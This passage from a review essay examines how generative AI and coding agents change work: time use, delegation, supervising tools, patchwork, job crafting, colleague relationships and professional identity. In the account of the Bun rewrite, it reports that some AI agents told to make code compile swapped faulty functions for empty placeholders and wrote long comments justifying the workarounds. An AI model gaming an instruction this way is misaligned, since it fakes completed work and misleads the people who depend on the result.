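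Dillon and colleagues could not see whether people spent the four extra hours without email on core work. They counted any block of at least 30 minutes in the working day without activity in the email program, so time spent on a difficult analysis counted the same as time spent shopping online.

That possibility deserves attention because Sun and colleagues count leisure as a form of crafting in their review of mostly older technologies. In two of the studies they reviewed, employees browsed, shopped or played games online at work to recover from stress. They also describe people who used technology to change when and where they worked, for example during the pandemic. The drop in email outside working hours suggests that generative AI can also help people change when they work.

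The trial has other limits. The typical participant with access to Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it, so whole teams had little chance to reorganise. The firms had volunteered to try an early version of Copilot, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells it. People in the comparison group could use other tools, such as ChatGPT, which would make Copilot's effect look smaller. Dillon and colleagues also cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings.

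### Evidence from software developers

In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) found that developers of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, shifted towards core work. Their evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers share code and organise projects. GitHub gave maintainers of highly ranked projects free access to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but kept the ranking formula and cut-off secret. Developers just above and below the cut-off should therefore be much alike, so a sudden difference between them may be an effect of Copilot.

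The main sample had 50,032 developers. Among those near the cut-off, free access raised coding from about 44% to 49% of their recorded activity and reduced project management from about 40% to 30%. Summaries of the study report these changes in relative terms, as a 12.4% rise and a 24.9% fall. The effects peaked in the third quarter after launch, then shrank to about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management.

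Hoffmann and colleagues counted developers' actions on public projects, such as uploading code or assigning a problem to someone. They did not measure time, although Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, presents these figures as proportions of developers' time. A single action can be uploading a day's code or closing a reported problem with a click. The researchers also could not see private projects, and 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer did nothing in public.

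The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Being on the favoured side of the cut-off raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only 6.1 percentage points. Suppose that all these extra users had previously spent the average 40% of their activity on project management, and then gave it up completely. The average across all developers near the cut-off would have fallen by

0.061 × 40 ≈ 2.5 percentage points,

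whereas Hoffmann and colleagues estimate a fall of 10. Either their data missed many Copilot users, or something besides developers' own use of Copilot differed between the two groups. The direction of the shift is plausible, and other methods of analysis gave a similar result, but the headline percentages are probably too high as estimates of what Copilot did.

### Delegating whole tasks to agents

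The tools in these studies mostly drafted, summarised or completed a piece of work on request. AI agents can take over more of a job because they carry out tasks with many steps, such as opening files, running programs and changing documents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

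People mostly gave Codex work to do, such as fixing faults, analysing data or drafting documents, whereas earlier research on ChatGPT found that nearly half of messages were requests for information or advice. During those months, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. In any given week, more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once, and these users delegated much more than the minor parts of their jobs.

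These users are still a minority. Fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the preceding four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users with organisational accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and they used software to estimate the length of each task. They measured what people asked of the agent, so their data do not show how people spent the rest of their day.

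Employees of AI developers know the tools better than staff in most other workplaces, and their work gives an idea of how far delegation can go. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes the development of an AI system of that name, includes an analysis of 769 task records from 56 people who worked on it. It reports that AI was involved in 96.5% of the tasks for which there was a clear answer. People had agents run training and testing cycles, prepare data and find out why experiments had failed. They also rated some tasks as infeasible without AI.

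Research on agents also gives little support to Law and Varanasi's conclusion that demand is moving towards routine tasks. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) found in *More Than Productivity?* that agents moved developers from implementing decisions towards making them. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* on developers at 500 companies that used the coding tool Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Their demand for AI rose as the models improved, which suggests that they did not just finish the same work sooner. Cursor took part in that study and benefits from the finding.

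Finished work increases less than the work delegated to AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Together, code completion and two generations of agents increased the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%. Johnston and colleagues, citing research by Demirer and others, attribute such gaps to the human work that remains between writing code and delivering a product.

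## What new work does managing the tool create?

People who hand a task to generative AI take on other tasks. They have to decide when to use the tool, tell it what to produce, and check and repair the result. Law and Varanasi call this work AI managerial labour. It takes time, so it affects how much people gain by delegating.

### The parts of AI managerial labour

Law and Varanasi define AI managerial labour as the new planning and execution tasks that people take on to get the most out of a tool and fit it into their work. Their cases cover supplying context, checking output, reworking it and configuring the tool.

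Workers must supply context because a chatbot has little other information about their project. Practitioners explained their overall goals, set character limits, asked for a particular style, and pasted in examples or code to start from. A few deliberately gave less context, either removing sensitive information to comply with rules or keeping their prompts vague in the hope of a surprising result.

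Checking was the most prominent activity after the tool produced something. One freelance developer read and validated everything because they did not trust the AI.

Some practitioners reworked AI output extensively by hand. One user-experience designer switched back and forth between AI tools and Photoshop to repair images. Developers edited Copilot's descriptions of their code changes, adding missing information and cutting what readers didn't need. Some people also began logging their corrections.

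Configuring means changing the tool itself or the way it runs. For example, fact-checkers hosted open-source models themselves to protect sensitive material. One developer kept Copilot switched off early in a project because its many suggestions got in the way of thinking.

Another developer adjusted a setting called temperature to get more precise and helpful answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that one word has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the first word's probability becomes

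0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

A lower temperature makes the output more predictable but not more accurate, because a wrong answer that was already likely becomes even more likely.

Law and Varanasi count all four activities as task crafting, but some fit the concept better than others. The developer who switched Copilot off changed a working condition for her own benefit, whereas the freelancer who had to read everything was dealing with a consequence of an earlier choice and would presumably have preferred to avoid the reading. In the demands–resources model, delegation reduces one demand and adds another. Law and Varanasi do not report how many hours any of this work takes, so their review doesn't show which demand is larger.

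Law and Varanasi warn that the new work may be hard for others to see. A client who receives a finished illustration does not see the failed prompts behind it. They expect that this could sour relations between workers and management.

### Patchwork, in recycling plants and in offices

Researchers had already described similar invisible work among people with far less say over their tools. For *Patchwork*, Fox, Shorey and colleagues (2023) observed and interviewed workers at two waste-handling sites in the United States, where AI and robots had arrived quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers were constantly calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines. Fox and colleagues called this patchwork, the human labour that fills the gap between what AI supposedly does and what it actually does.

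Two of the researchers spent dozens of hours at a recycling facility. According to the Moody College of Communication at the University of Texas at Austin, the robots there identified items by features such as size and shape, picked them up by suction and sorted them into piles. They were meant to work without human help. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of retail work, gives two examples of patchwork: a worker moves a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up, or mops up the water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind.

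Law and Varanasi summarise three forms of patchwork. People fill in when a machine fails, watch over a machine that supposedly runs itself, or work alongside a machine to help it adapt to changing conditions such as the weather. Checking and reworking AI output closely resemble the first form, because the designer in Photoshop and the worker with the mop both finish a job that the machine left incomplete.

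Better models should reduce the time people spend fixing the tool's output more than the time they spend explaining what they want, because even a capable human assistant would need that context.

Office workers also tend to have more control than the waste workers did. Many of the practitioners in the reviewed studies chose their tools and could stop using them. They can also use the tool to help fix its own errors, for example by asking a chatbot to find the mistake in its code, though they then have to check that answer too. At the waste sites, according to *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), workers devised their fixes from local knowledge, without help from the technology.

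*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* also repeats a warning from Fox and colleagues that patchwork hides the machine's shortcomings, and so the worker too. This could easily happen in an office. If a designer always corrects the hands in generated portraits before anyone else sees them, her manager may conclude that the tool draws hands well and shorten her deadlines.

Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an essay from an advocacy organisation, predicts that technology firms will push many white-collar workers into hidden, outsourced jobs overseeing AI. It cites contractors in the Philippines and Kenya who have removed violent material from social media and AI training data. Law and Varanasi's cases offer little evidence for or against this forecast because they mostly concern people who added AI oversight to jobs they already had.

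### Is technology crafting a new form of job crafting?

Law and Varanasi treat some of this work as technology crafting, which they propose as a new form of job crafting. They define it as action aimed only at reconfiguring a particular technology to improve one's experience of work. Their examples include curating prompts, adjusting a model's settings and deciding when a tool should be active. At the extreme, a worker might train a model further on their own data to do one task better.

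They argue that technology crafting differs from earlier forms in two ways:

- It requires continuous interaction with the tool, which takes up time.
- The tool's inner workings are opaque, so professionals struggle to predict what their changes will do.

There is a stronger case for studying this behaviour than for making it a new category of job crafting. Wrzesniewski and Dutton distinguished forms of crafting by whether the worker changes tasks, relationships or the meaning of the job. Law and Varanasi's two reasons for a new category instead concern how the change takes place and how predictable it is. Relationships also need continuing attention and can be hard to predict. For example, a hairdresser who tells clients about herself in the hope of friendlier conversations is doing relational crafting, even though she cannot know how they will respond.

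The two grounds also fit some of the examples poorly. Switching Copilot off takes a moment and has a predictable result. Running a model on one's own computer requires maintenance, but its main benefit, keeping documents away from an outside company, does not depend on understanding how the model works. Prompting fits both grounds much better, but people often write prompts just to get a task done, and only some prompts, such as a template that someone refines and reuses, reconfigure the tool.

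Task crafting already includes changing how one does a task, and people customised their tools long before ChatGPT, as accountants did when they wrote spreadsheet macros to improve their work. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xu and others that treats the reconfigurability and customisability of information technology as influences on job crafting. Law and Varanasi contrast generative AI mainly with algorithmic management, in which software directs workers who have little control over it. The contrast is fair, but it leaves out spreadsheets and other tools that workers could always adapt.

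Technology crafting is still worth measuring separately, because a single change to a tool can alter many tasks at once, and a questionnaire about the number or kind of tasks someone does might miss it. To show that it is a distinct form of job crafting, researchers would need to find that people's answers about adjusting tools cluster separately from their answers about changing tasks, and preferably that the two have different consequences. Law and Varanasi's qualitative review cannot test this, so for now technology crafting is best understood as task crafting done through a tool.

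The six-item "AI-crafting scale" by Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) has a similar name but measures something different. Their paper, *Embracing artificial intelligence (AI) with job crafting*, studied how and why service employees craft their jobs to adjust to AI, including how this crafting spreads from leaders to employees. Sun and colleagues list the scale as the instrument in one of the 40 articles they reviewed. Qiao describes what appears to be the same scale as a measure of employees' proactive adjustments to AI at work, adapted from the original job crafting framework.

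Workers can adapt their jobs to the technology (AI crafting) without adapting the technology to their jobs (technology crafting). For example, if a hotel uses AI to answer guests' routine questions, a receptionist might respond by spending more time on complaints but never touch the AI's settings. A high score on the AI crafting scale is therefore weak evidence of technology crafting.

### Does the new work cancel the time saved?

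Delegation can fail to free up time because each task needs too much supervision, or because people take on more tasks. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With a chatbot, the worker spends 10 minutes on the prompt and 15 minutes checking the draft, and a quarter of the drafts are so poor that she has to write the report herself after all. Her average time per report is

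10 + 15 + ¼ × 60 = 40 minutes.

She saves 20 minutes per report, and the tool would stop saving her time only if about 58% of the drafts failed. But if she used to write six reports a week and now writes nine, she still spends six hours a week on them, because supervising the tool and writing the extra reports take up all the time it frees.

Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, found signs of both effects among its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025. In nearly every category of task, respondents reported on balance that using Claude slightly reduced the time they spent and considerably increased how much they produced.

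However, the answers about time clustered at opposite extremes, and some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Some had to debug and clean up its code, and make sense of code they had not written. Others spent the extra time on things they valued, such as testing more thoroughly or persisting with a problem they would once have abandoned.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, though they may have interpreted that phrase differently. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, and one said Claude was excellent when checking the work took little effort compared with creating it. The effort of explaining a task also mattered. One engineer rarely used Claude for tasks likely to take less than ten minutes, and another found that giving it everything they knew about the team's code could take longer than doing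 the task themselves.

The survey gives a rough idea of how much work was new. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of this Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Multiplying the two averages gives

0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16,

or about a sixth of all their work. It included exploratory research, useful extras such as interactive charts, and small repairs that people had been putting off. Anthropic could not establish where any saved time went.

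These figures call for caution because Anthropic sells Claude and everyone surveyed worked there. The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may have overstated the benefits. About half of the responses came from open invitations on internal channels, which probably attracted people with strong views. The rest came from direct messages to 207 employees, 31% of whom replied.

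Respondents estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, but Anthropic cites a METR study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic also reports that accepted code changes per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. This is firmer evidence of higher output than the respondents' estimates, but it doesn't show that the engineers saved time.

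Ranganathan and Ye (2026) found stronger signs of work expanding at a US technology company with about 200 employees. In an interview with Counts, published by the University of California, Ye describes eight months of fieldwork in which she regularly watched people work and attended their meetings. She also conducted more than 40 interviews across different parts of the company. She and Ranganathan concluded that generative AI intensified work in three ways:

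- People took on tasks that would once have belonged to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted.
- Work filled former breaks, as people sent prompts over lunch, before meetings or in the evening.
- People kept several tasks going at once, sometimes with multiple AI agents running in the background.

The company had not required anyone to use AI, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026). Ye explains that voluntary effort can become an obligation when people produce more because they can, others come to expect the higher output, and those expectations push people to do even more. Employees often described a sense of momentum while using the tools, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect.

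This is good evidence that work can intensify without managers ordering it. However, the research was still in progress and covered one company, and the published accounts include no comparison group or measurements of hours. The company may also have been getting busier for other reasons. Dillon and colleagues saw no such expansion in their Copilot trial, but they tested an office assistant, mostly before agents could work in the background. Both findings may therefore hold in their own settings.

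When people choose tasks that are easy to verify, checking and repair probably don't use up all the time the tool saves, though they can if the tool needs a lot of guidance. Additional work may use up more of the saving, at least in technology firms. Whether that is a loss depends partly on whether people wanted the additional work and can stop doing it.

### Supervising a team of agents

In May 2026, the software engineer Jarred Sumner took on the very large additional task of supervising AI agents as they rewrote Bun, a program he created that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. Rust, another language, can prevent many of these faults automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated the whole program in 11 days, with about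 64 running at once at the peak.

His work included all four parts of AI managerial labour, but he did much less of the checking and repair by hand.

| Activity | Earlier case from Law and Varanasi | Sumner's project |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying context | People put goals and examples in a prompt | He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide for the agents |
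| Checking | A freelancer reads everything | At least two agents reviewed each change, and he checked their reviews and read much of the code |
| Reworking | A designer repairs images by hand | Agents made the repairs, and he changed their instructions when errors recurred |
| Configuring | A developer switches suggestions off | He banned certain commands and limited the agents' use of memory |

Sumner first tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When he started the full run, the agents began interfering with one another's work within about two minutes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, he told the agents to get the code to compile, or turn into a program the computer can run. Some replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, which met the instruction without fixing the functions. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing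 agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and looked for problems of this kind. When he found one, he had Claude change the process that had produced the faulty code, because with more than a million new lines he could not have corrected everything by hand. He gave each reviewing agent only the proposed change, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and told it to assume the code was wrong.

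The project was unusually easy to verify. Bun's test suite did not depend on the language the program was written in, so Sumner could run the same tests, with more than a million checks, on the new version. He also confirmed that the agents had not skipped any. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Several came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, a line written as a check for developers also did necessary work, and Rust leaves such checks out of the released version. Writers and designers seldom have anything like Bun's tests, so they would have to judge far more of the result themselves.

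The AI use cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but says his team would never have spent that year on it. The project therefore took much less labour than doing the same work by hand, but it did not free up a year of anyone's time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the project "extremely sophisticated", so it shows what an expert could do in mid-2026 rather than what most developers were doing.

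Sumner had written the first version of Bun largely by hand over a year, and that experience helped him recognise when the agents were going wrong. Some engineers at Anthropic worry that people who delegate most of their coding will lose this ability. The company calls this the "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's code takes the same skills that may weaken when Claude writes it. One engineer occasionally solves a problem without Claude, even when Claude could do it easily, to stay in practice.

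## How do relationships and the boundaries between jobs change?

People who hand a task to generative AI may also stop asking a colleague for help, or start doing part of that colleague's job. Law and Varanasi found examples of both, though they describe their evidence of relational crafting as preliminary. Most of the examples give the view of the person who made the change, and seldom include the view of the colleague who is no longer asked for help or no longer does the work.

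### Asking a tool for a colleague's opinion

Practitioners asked generative AI to criticise their work, suggest alternatives and help with half-formed ideas. One designer used ChatGPT to set checkpoints throughout a project for comparing the work so far with the intended result. Others compared using the tools to a quick brainstorm with another person. Law and Varanasi suggest that because a chatbot replies in conversation, people expect it to help the way a colleague would.

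Under the usual definition of relational crafting, a designer who asks ChatGPT for criticism has changed a working relationship only if she now asks her colleagues less often or for something different. If she works alone and had nobody to ask, she has only changed how she does a task. *Approach or avoidance?*, an article on job crafting and generative AI, argues, however, that earlier theory assumed human partners and that responsive tools blur the boundary between people and machines.

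Many of the reviewed examples leave open whether AI replaced a colleague. For instance, Law and Varanasi write that a few UX practitioners replaced their collaborators with AI to explore hypothetical scenarios. Their cases come from one researcher's study of their own experience. The researcher had a chatbot play a wider range of users than those interviewed, and asked ChatGPT to speak for a set of computer chips about their role in the project. No colleague would normally have spoken for the chips, so this was probably an extra exercise that replaced nobody.

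Designers and speech-language pathologists also made new contacts outside their own workplaces by exchanging generative AI prompts in online groups.

### Why people go around a colleague

Law and Varanasi report several reasons for depending less on other people, and the reason often affects who gains.

| Reason | What happened | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing a busy specialist | People asked the tool instead of an overburdened expert | The expert, who has fewer interruptions |
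| Saving money | Start-up designers had ChatGPT assess the wording in their product | A writer whom the company might have hired |
| Avoiding delay | Creative leads made their own material for client pitches | Artists, who have less say in the pitch |
| Coping with power cuts and poor internet | Graphic designers brainstormed with ChatGPT | Clients, who contribute less to early ideas |
| Escaping stressful contact | A chatbot made routine calls for telephone operators | The older adults who received the calls |

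Someone who decides not to bother a busy specialist with a question means it as a favour, but is also guessing that the specialist would rather not be asked.

In a 2023 study of game-industry professionals by Vimpari and colleagues, the creative leads "side-stepped" the artists to avoid waiting for them, which saved the leads time. Law and Varanasi do not report what the artists thought. Some might be glad to avoid sketching for pitches that fail, while others might find that a client has already approved a look they would have advised against.

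The start-up case is less clearly the workers' choice. Law and Varanasi present it as a way to avoid the cost of hiring a writer, but the practitioner they quote does not mention cost. Designers rarely decide whom a company hires, so they, like the telephone operators, may have been adapting to someone else's decision.

The graphic designers with unreliable internet chose ChatGPT, although it also needs a connection. A few typed messages are presumably easier to fit between power cuts than a live discussion with a client.

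### How jobs break into pieces

Law and Varanasi argue that changes like these turn whole jobs into something resembling piecework. The word usually refers to work paid by the unit, but they use it for dividing complex work into small pieces that people with different skills can do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Practitioners divide their own work into parts and identify those that a tool can do by itself.
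2. They give those parts to the tool and work on the rest, sometimes with its help.
3. Since the tool can also do parts of other people's jobs, practitioners take on some of those parts as well.
4. Jobs that used to be separate begin to overlap, and some lose tasks to their neighbours.

They add that safeguards can disappear along with the old boundaries between jobs. Suppose a newsroom's translator translates interviews into English and also warns reporters when a phrase has a double meaning. If a fact-checker starts translating the interviews with ChatGPT instead, reporters will still get the English text but may no longer get the warnings.

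A practitioner who uses AI may gain control, because she divides up the job herself and oversees the pieces she gives away, while in traditional piecework somebody else usually divides it. In the best case, she keeps the parts she finds fulfilling without passing the tedious ones to a badly paid person.

But she may have less choice than it seems, because the tool's strengths tend to determine which tasks she gives it. If correcting generated images is much faster than drawing, an illustrator who prefers to draw risks falling behind those who use the tool. That pressure probably grows as the tools improve and more of the job becomes quicker to delegate.

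Power can also shift between neighbouring roles. A creative lead who can produce a presentable image relies less on the artists, who need the lead's approval as much as before.

The hidden work of prompting can also affect how employers judge creative staff. In an article from VU Amsterdam, the researcher Hafermalz warns that organisations that underestimate the maker behind an AI-generated image may undervalue creative talent and make the wrong decisions about people and resources.

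The piecework argument is an interpretation. Law and Varanasi report no case of researchers following a whole job over time to see which parts left it and where they went. The evidence for the third step is better, because Ranganathan and Ye saw employees take on other people's tasks.

### Junior consultants and their AI mentors

For *Generation AI* (2025), Mayer, Baygi and Buwalda studied entry-level professionals at a management consultancy, where junior staff traditionally learn by asking their seniors. In LMU Munich's interview *How AI is transforming entry-level jobs*, Mayer explains that junior consultants used ChatGPT, Copilot and Midjourney for routine tasks and to improve presentations. Many also used such tools for "self-mentoring", for example to prepare for a salary negotiation or a performance review. According to Sun and colleagues, some professionals began to treat generative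 AI as a work confidant or even a career mentor, which reduced their contact with colleagues and may have made them feel more isolated at work.

The juniors became more independent because they could answer many questions without asking a senior colleague. But when a junior asks how to check a client's figures, her manager learns that she does not know how and can teach her. Mayer reports that managers now find it harder to notice such gaps, and that juniors have fewer chances to learn from experienced people. Questions and solutions typed into a chatbot also tend to stay there instead of reaching the rest of the team. Mayer also doubts that AI can replace a mentor, who introduces a junior to the right people and brings her onto projects.

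The tools also made it harder for juniors to stand out. AI can make one person's work more creative, but it often makes a group's work more alike, and it is hard to tell from a polished document who did the thinking. Some juniors responded by trying to improve how others saw them, which Mayer and her co-authors call **signal crafting**. They showed managers a useful prompt, taught senior colleagues to use the tools, or developed a language model that could help their department. Sun and colleagues write that employees may position themselves as pioneers or experts in this way.

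Signal crafting overlaps with forms of job crafting that researchers already recognised. In Wrzesniewski and Dutton's theory, one reason people craft their jobs is to have a good image, and a junior who teaches her manager to write prompts is changing a working relationship for that reason. The new term is still useful for describing how juniors came to bring their seniors fewer questions and more demonstrations.

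Managers had more mixed feelings. They received documents that looked excellent but could contain invented facts, and they didn't have time to check everything. They also struggled to decide whether the best juniors were those who prompted well or those who didn't need the tools. LMU Munich reports that the firm introduced a training programme in basic skills and interim checks in which juniors explain how they reached their results. The checks restore some of the lost contact, but the employer initiates them, and juniors are accounting for their work rather than asking for advice.

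The boundary between junior and senior work also moved. According to LMU Munich School of Management's *Starting a career with AI* (2026), junior consultants used to spend two to three years mainly on preparatory work, but now join projects and visit clients earlier. Some manage client projects in their first or second year. Juniors who take on more senior work are not automatically promoted or paid more.

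Since this is a qualitative study of one firm, it cannot show how much contact fell or whether AI made anyone lonelier. But it includes the managers' perspective, which is missing from most of the cases Law and Varanasi collected.

### Technologies that bring people together

Other technologies have often increased contact between people. In one study that Sun and colleagues reviewed, retail employees used AI-enabled tools to talk to more customers across language barriers and build trust with them. In another, employees used social media to organise social events and make friends at work. In a third, people used digital technology to find emotional support and felt less isolated.

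Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast with generative AI to what each technology allows people to do. A translation tool or a social network connects a worker to another person, while a chatbot can answer in that person's place. Generative AI can also connect people, as when a shop assistant uses ChatGPT to translate so she can talk with a customer. But if she asks it about a product instead of asking a colleague, it replaces a conversation between them.

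### Do people who use AI ask for help less often?

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested whether using AI makes people less inclined to turn to a colleague afterwards. They asked 248 knowledge workers in the United States to imagine working on a presentation due the same day. Each participant read ten short scenarios, eight in which they had used AI for a task and two in which they had not. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

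Their average rating was 0.24 points lower when they had used AI. The size of the drop varied by task.

| Task | Drop when AI was used |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 points |
| Getting feedback on the work | 0.26 points |
| Seeking reassurance | 0.17 points, not statistically significant |
| Looking up information | 0.12 points, not statistically significant |

People wanted a colleague's help most for reassurance and least for looking up information, which some preferred not to bother anyone about. The wish for a colleague's help dropped clearly only for brainstorming and feedback, which practitioners in Law and Varanasi's review also sought from chatbots. Whether AI did the task or only assisted made no clear difference, nor did whether it had access to company documents.

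It mattered much more whether colleagues could see the exchange. In half of the AI scenarios, participants used the tool in a workspace they shared with their team, and in the other half they used it privately. Ratings were 0.306 points lower for private use. Combining this gap with the average drop of 0.24 gives a rough estimate for each kind of use:

private: 0.24 + 0.306 / 2 ≈ 0.39 points lower than without AI

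shared: 0.24 − 0.306 / 2 ≈ 0.09 points lower than without AI

Most of the drop therefore comes from private use. Participants explained that colleagues who had seen the exchange would need less background and would know that the person had already tried. A shared workspace would also help with the problem Mayer describes, where people share questions and ideas only with their own chatbot.

Being seen using AI can hurt a worker's reputation. Chow and colleagues cite research in which people judged AI users to be lazier, less competent or less trustworthy. In a study by the software company Atlassian, employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI for a project, even when the work was equally good. Signal crafting therefore works only if the audience admires skill with AI. Some workers may prefer not to mention their use of it. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*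 examines why consultants disclose or conceal theirs.

The experiment is good evidence that using AI affects what people intend to do, but they may not act as they intend. All the participants already used AI at least a few times a week, and the same-day deadline gave them a reason not to wait for a colleague. Chow and colleagues also conclude that relationships are more vulnerable among non-managers, because these participants scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on willingness to seek help. That comparison used only the AI scenarios and included just 21 managers, who may be more willing to ask for help with or without AI.

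Evidence from actual workplaces is mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China by Yu and others, in which people who collaborated more with AI sought less help. They also cite research that linked frequent use of AI both to loneliness and to helping colleagues more. In Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft's Copilot, regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, so it did not obviously cut them off from other people.

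Colleagues may welcome fewer questions, because constant requests for help can cause exhaustion, which researchers call "collaborative overload". But the same colleagues may later receive "workslop", poorly checked AI output that takes effort to interpret or correct. The person who used AI has then saved time by creating extra work for them, and would probably not notice that work when judging whether the tool had helped.

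### Can AI take a teammate's place?

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI can provide some of the benefits of a human teammate. Professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a working day developing a product idea for a real need in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one person from research and development. Independent evaluators rated the proposals. The working paper covers 776 participants, and the later journal version covers 791.

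Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. This supports Law and Varanasi's claim that the tools let people take on parts of neighbouring jobs, and suggests that they can do so well, at least for early product ideas.

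AI improved the ideas people came up with but helped them much less in picking the best one. A colleague may therefore be more useful for choosing between ideas than for producing them. If so, the large drop in requests to brainstorm in Chow and colleagues' experiment may harm the work less than a similar drop in requests for a second opinion would.

People who used AI also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions than people who worked alone without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can fill part of a teammate's social role. But they measured feelings about one day's work, which can't show whether people who rely on AI for months become isolated or miss out on a mentor's support. The experiment also couldn't show how colleagues fare when people turn to AI instead of them, because the researchers decided who worked alone and nobody lost an existing partner.

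The trial took place in the summer of 2024, according to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an article by co-author Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, so individuals with newer tools might outperform a pair rather than just match one. But adding AI can also reduce a team's performance. The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which AI outperformed humans at a task, yet the team's overall performance fell because of lower trust and poor coordination.

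## How does the meaning of the work change?

People who give part of their job to generative AI may come to see the whole job differently. Law and Varanasi describe some practitioners who felt they were turning into assistants to the tool, and others who began to place their worth in their ideas rather than their technique. As this second group gained experience, they came to see themselves as managers of the tools.

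Re-framing is cognitive crafting because these people changed how they saw their jobs in order to cope. Workers don't choose to feel demoted to an assistant, so that feeling is better understood as a reason for crafting than as a form of it.

### Assistants and directors

*An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 14 professionals in the Finnish game industry, held in late 2022. One of them, a narrative designer, imagined working with an image generator. He began with "If I were using something like Midjourney" and described fixing a character's jacket and extra fingers as "the assistant to the AI". Law and Varanasi take their most vivid example from this interview, but they describe the speaker as a graphic artist who had already handed his ideas to Midjourney and called the change "heartbreaking".

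He was therefore describing a fear about what his work could become, and his words aren't evidence that any artist's tasks had changed. He found it heartbreaking to think of handing over the heart of a concept, not of giving up drawing. This complicates the idea of re-framing, because people who place their worth in their ideas are secure only as long as they still come up with those ideas themselves.

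Most of the other participants agreed that working with an image generator changes their role, for example from making images to directing a tool that makes them, but they disagreed about whether this was welcome. One team lead expected artists to be "super happy" to paint over images from Midjourney. Some participants cared most about the finished game and were glad to lose tedious steps, while others enjoyed the process of making it and felt that the tool took away the most rewarding part.

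Several participants also expected people to value ideas more and technical skill less, a shift Law and Varanasi call re-framing. However, most were still exploring the tools rather than using them in production, so these were largely predictions. Law and Varanasi cite no particular study for re-framing itself, so it is hard to tell how many practitioners did it or what they had given up.

### What separates crisis from growth?

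Law and Varanasi explain these reactions through identity threat. A change in people's role can threaten their professional identity, which is their sense of who they are through their occupation. According to research they cite on immigrant professionals adapting to new workplaces, such a threat can lead to a crisis or to growth. Law and Varanasi see a crisis among practitioners who handed over tasks central to their identity and then felt that AI devalued their role. They see growth among those who reframed their role and came to see AI as a positive force.

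This describes the two outcomes but doesn't explain why a person ends up with one or the other. Law and Varanasi include seeing AI as a positive force in what they mean by growth, so it can't also be the cause of growth. The importance of the lost task doesn't fully explain the difference either, because a designer who moves her sense of worth from technique to ideas has presumably also given up something central.

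Other studies suggest a better candidate, how much of the work a person still does. For *If the Machine Is As Good As Me*, Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024) had 21 people aged 20 to 27 keep a diary for two weeks in 2023. Law and Varanasi count them as knowledge workers. All had work experience, but at the time they were taking a full-time course in which they wrote a consulting-style report on the future of an industry. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

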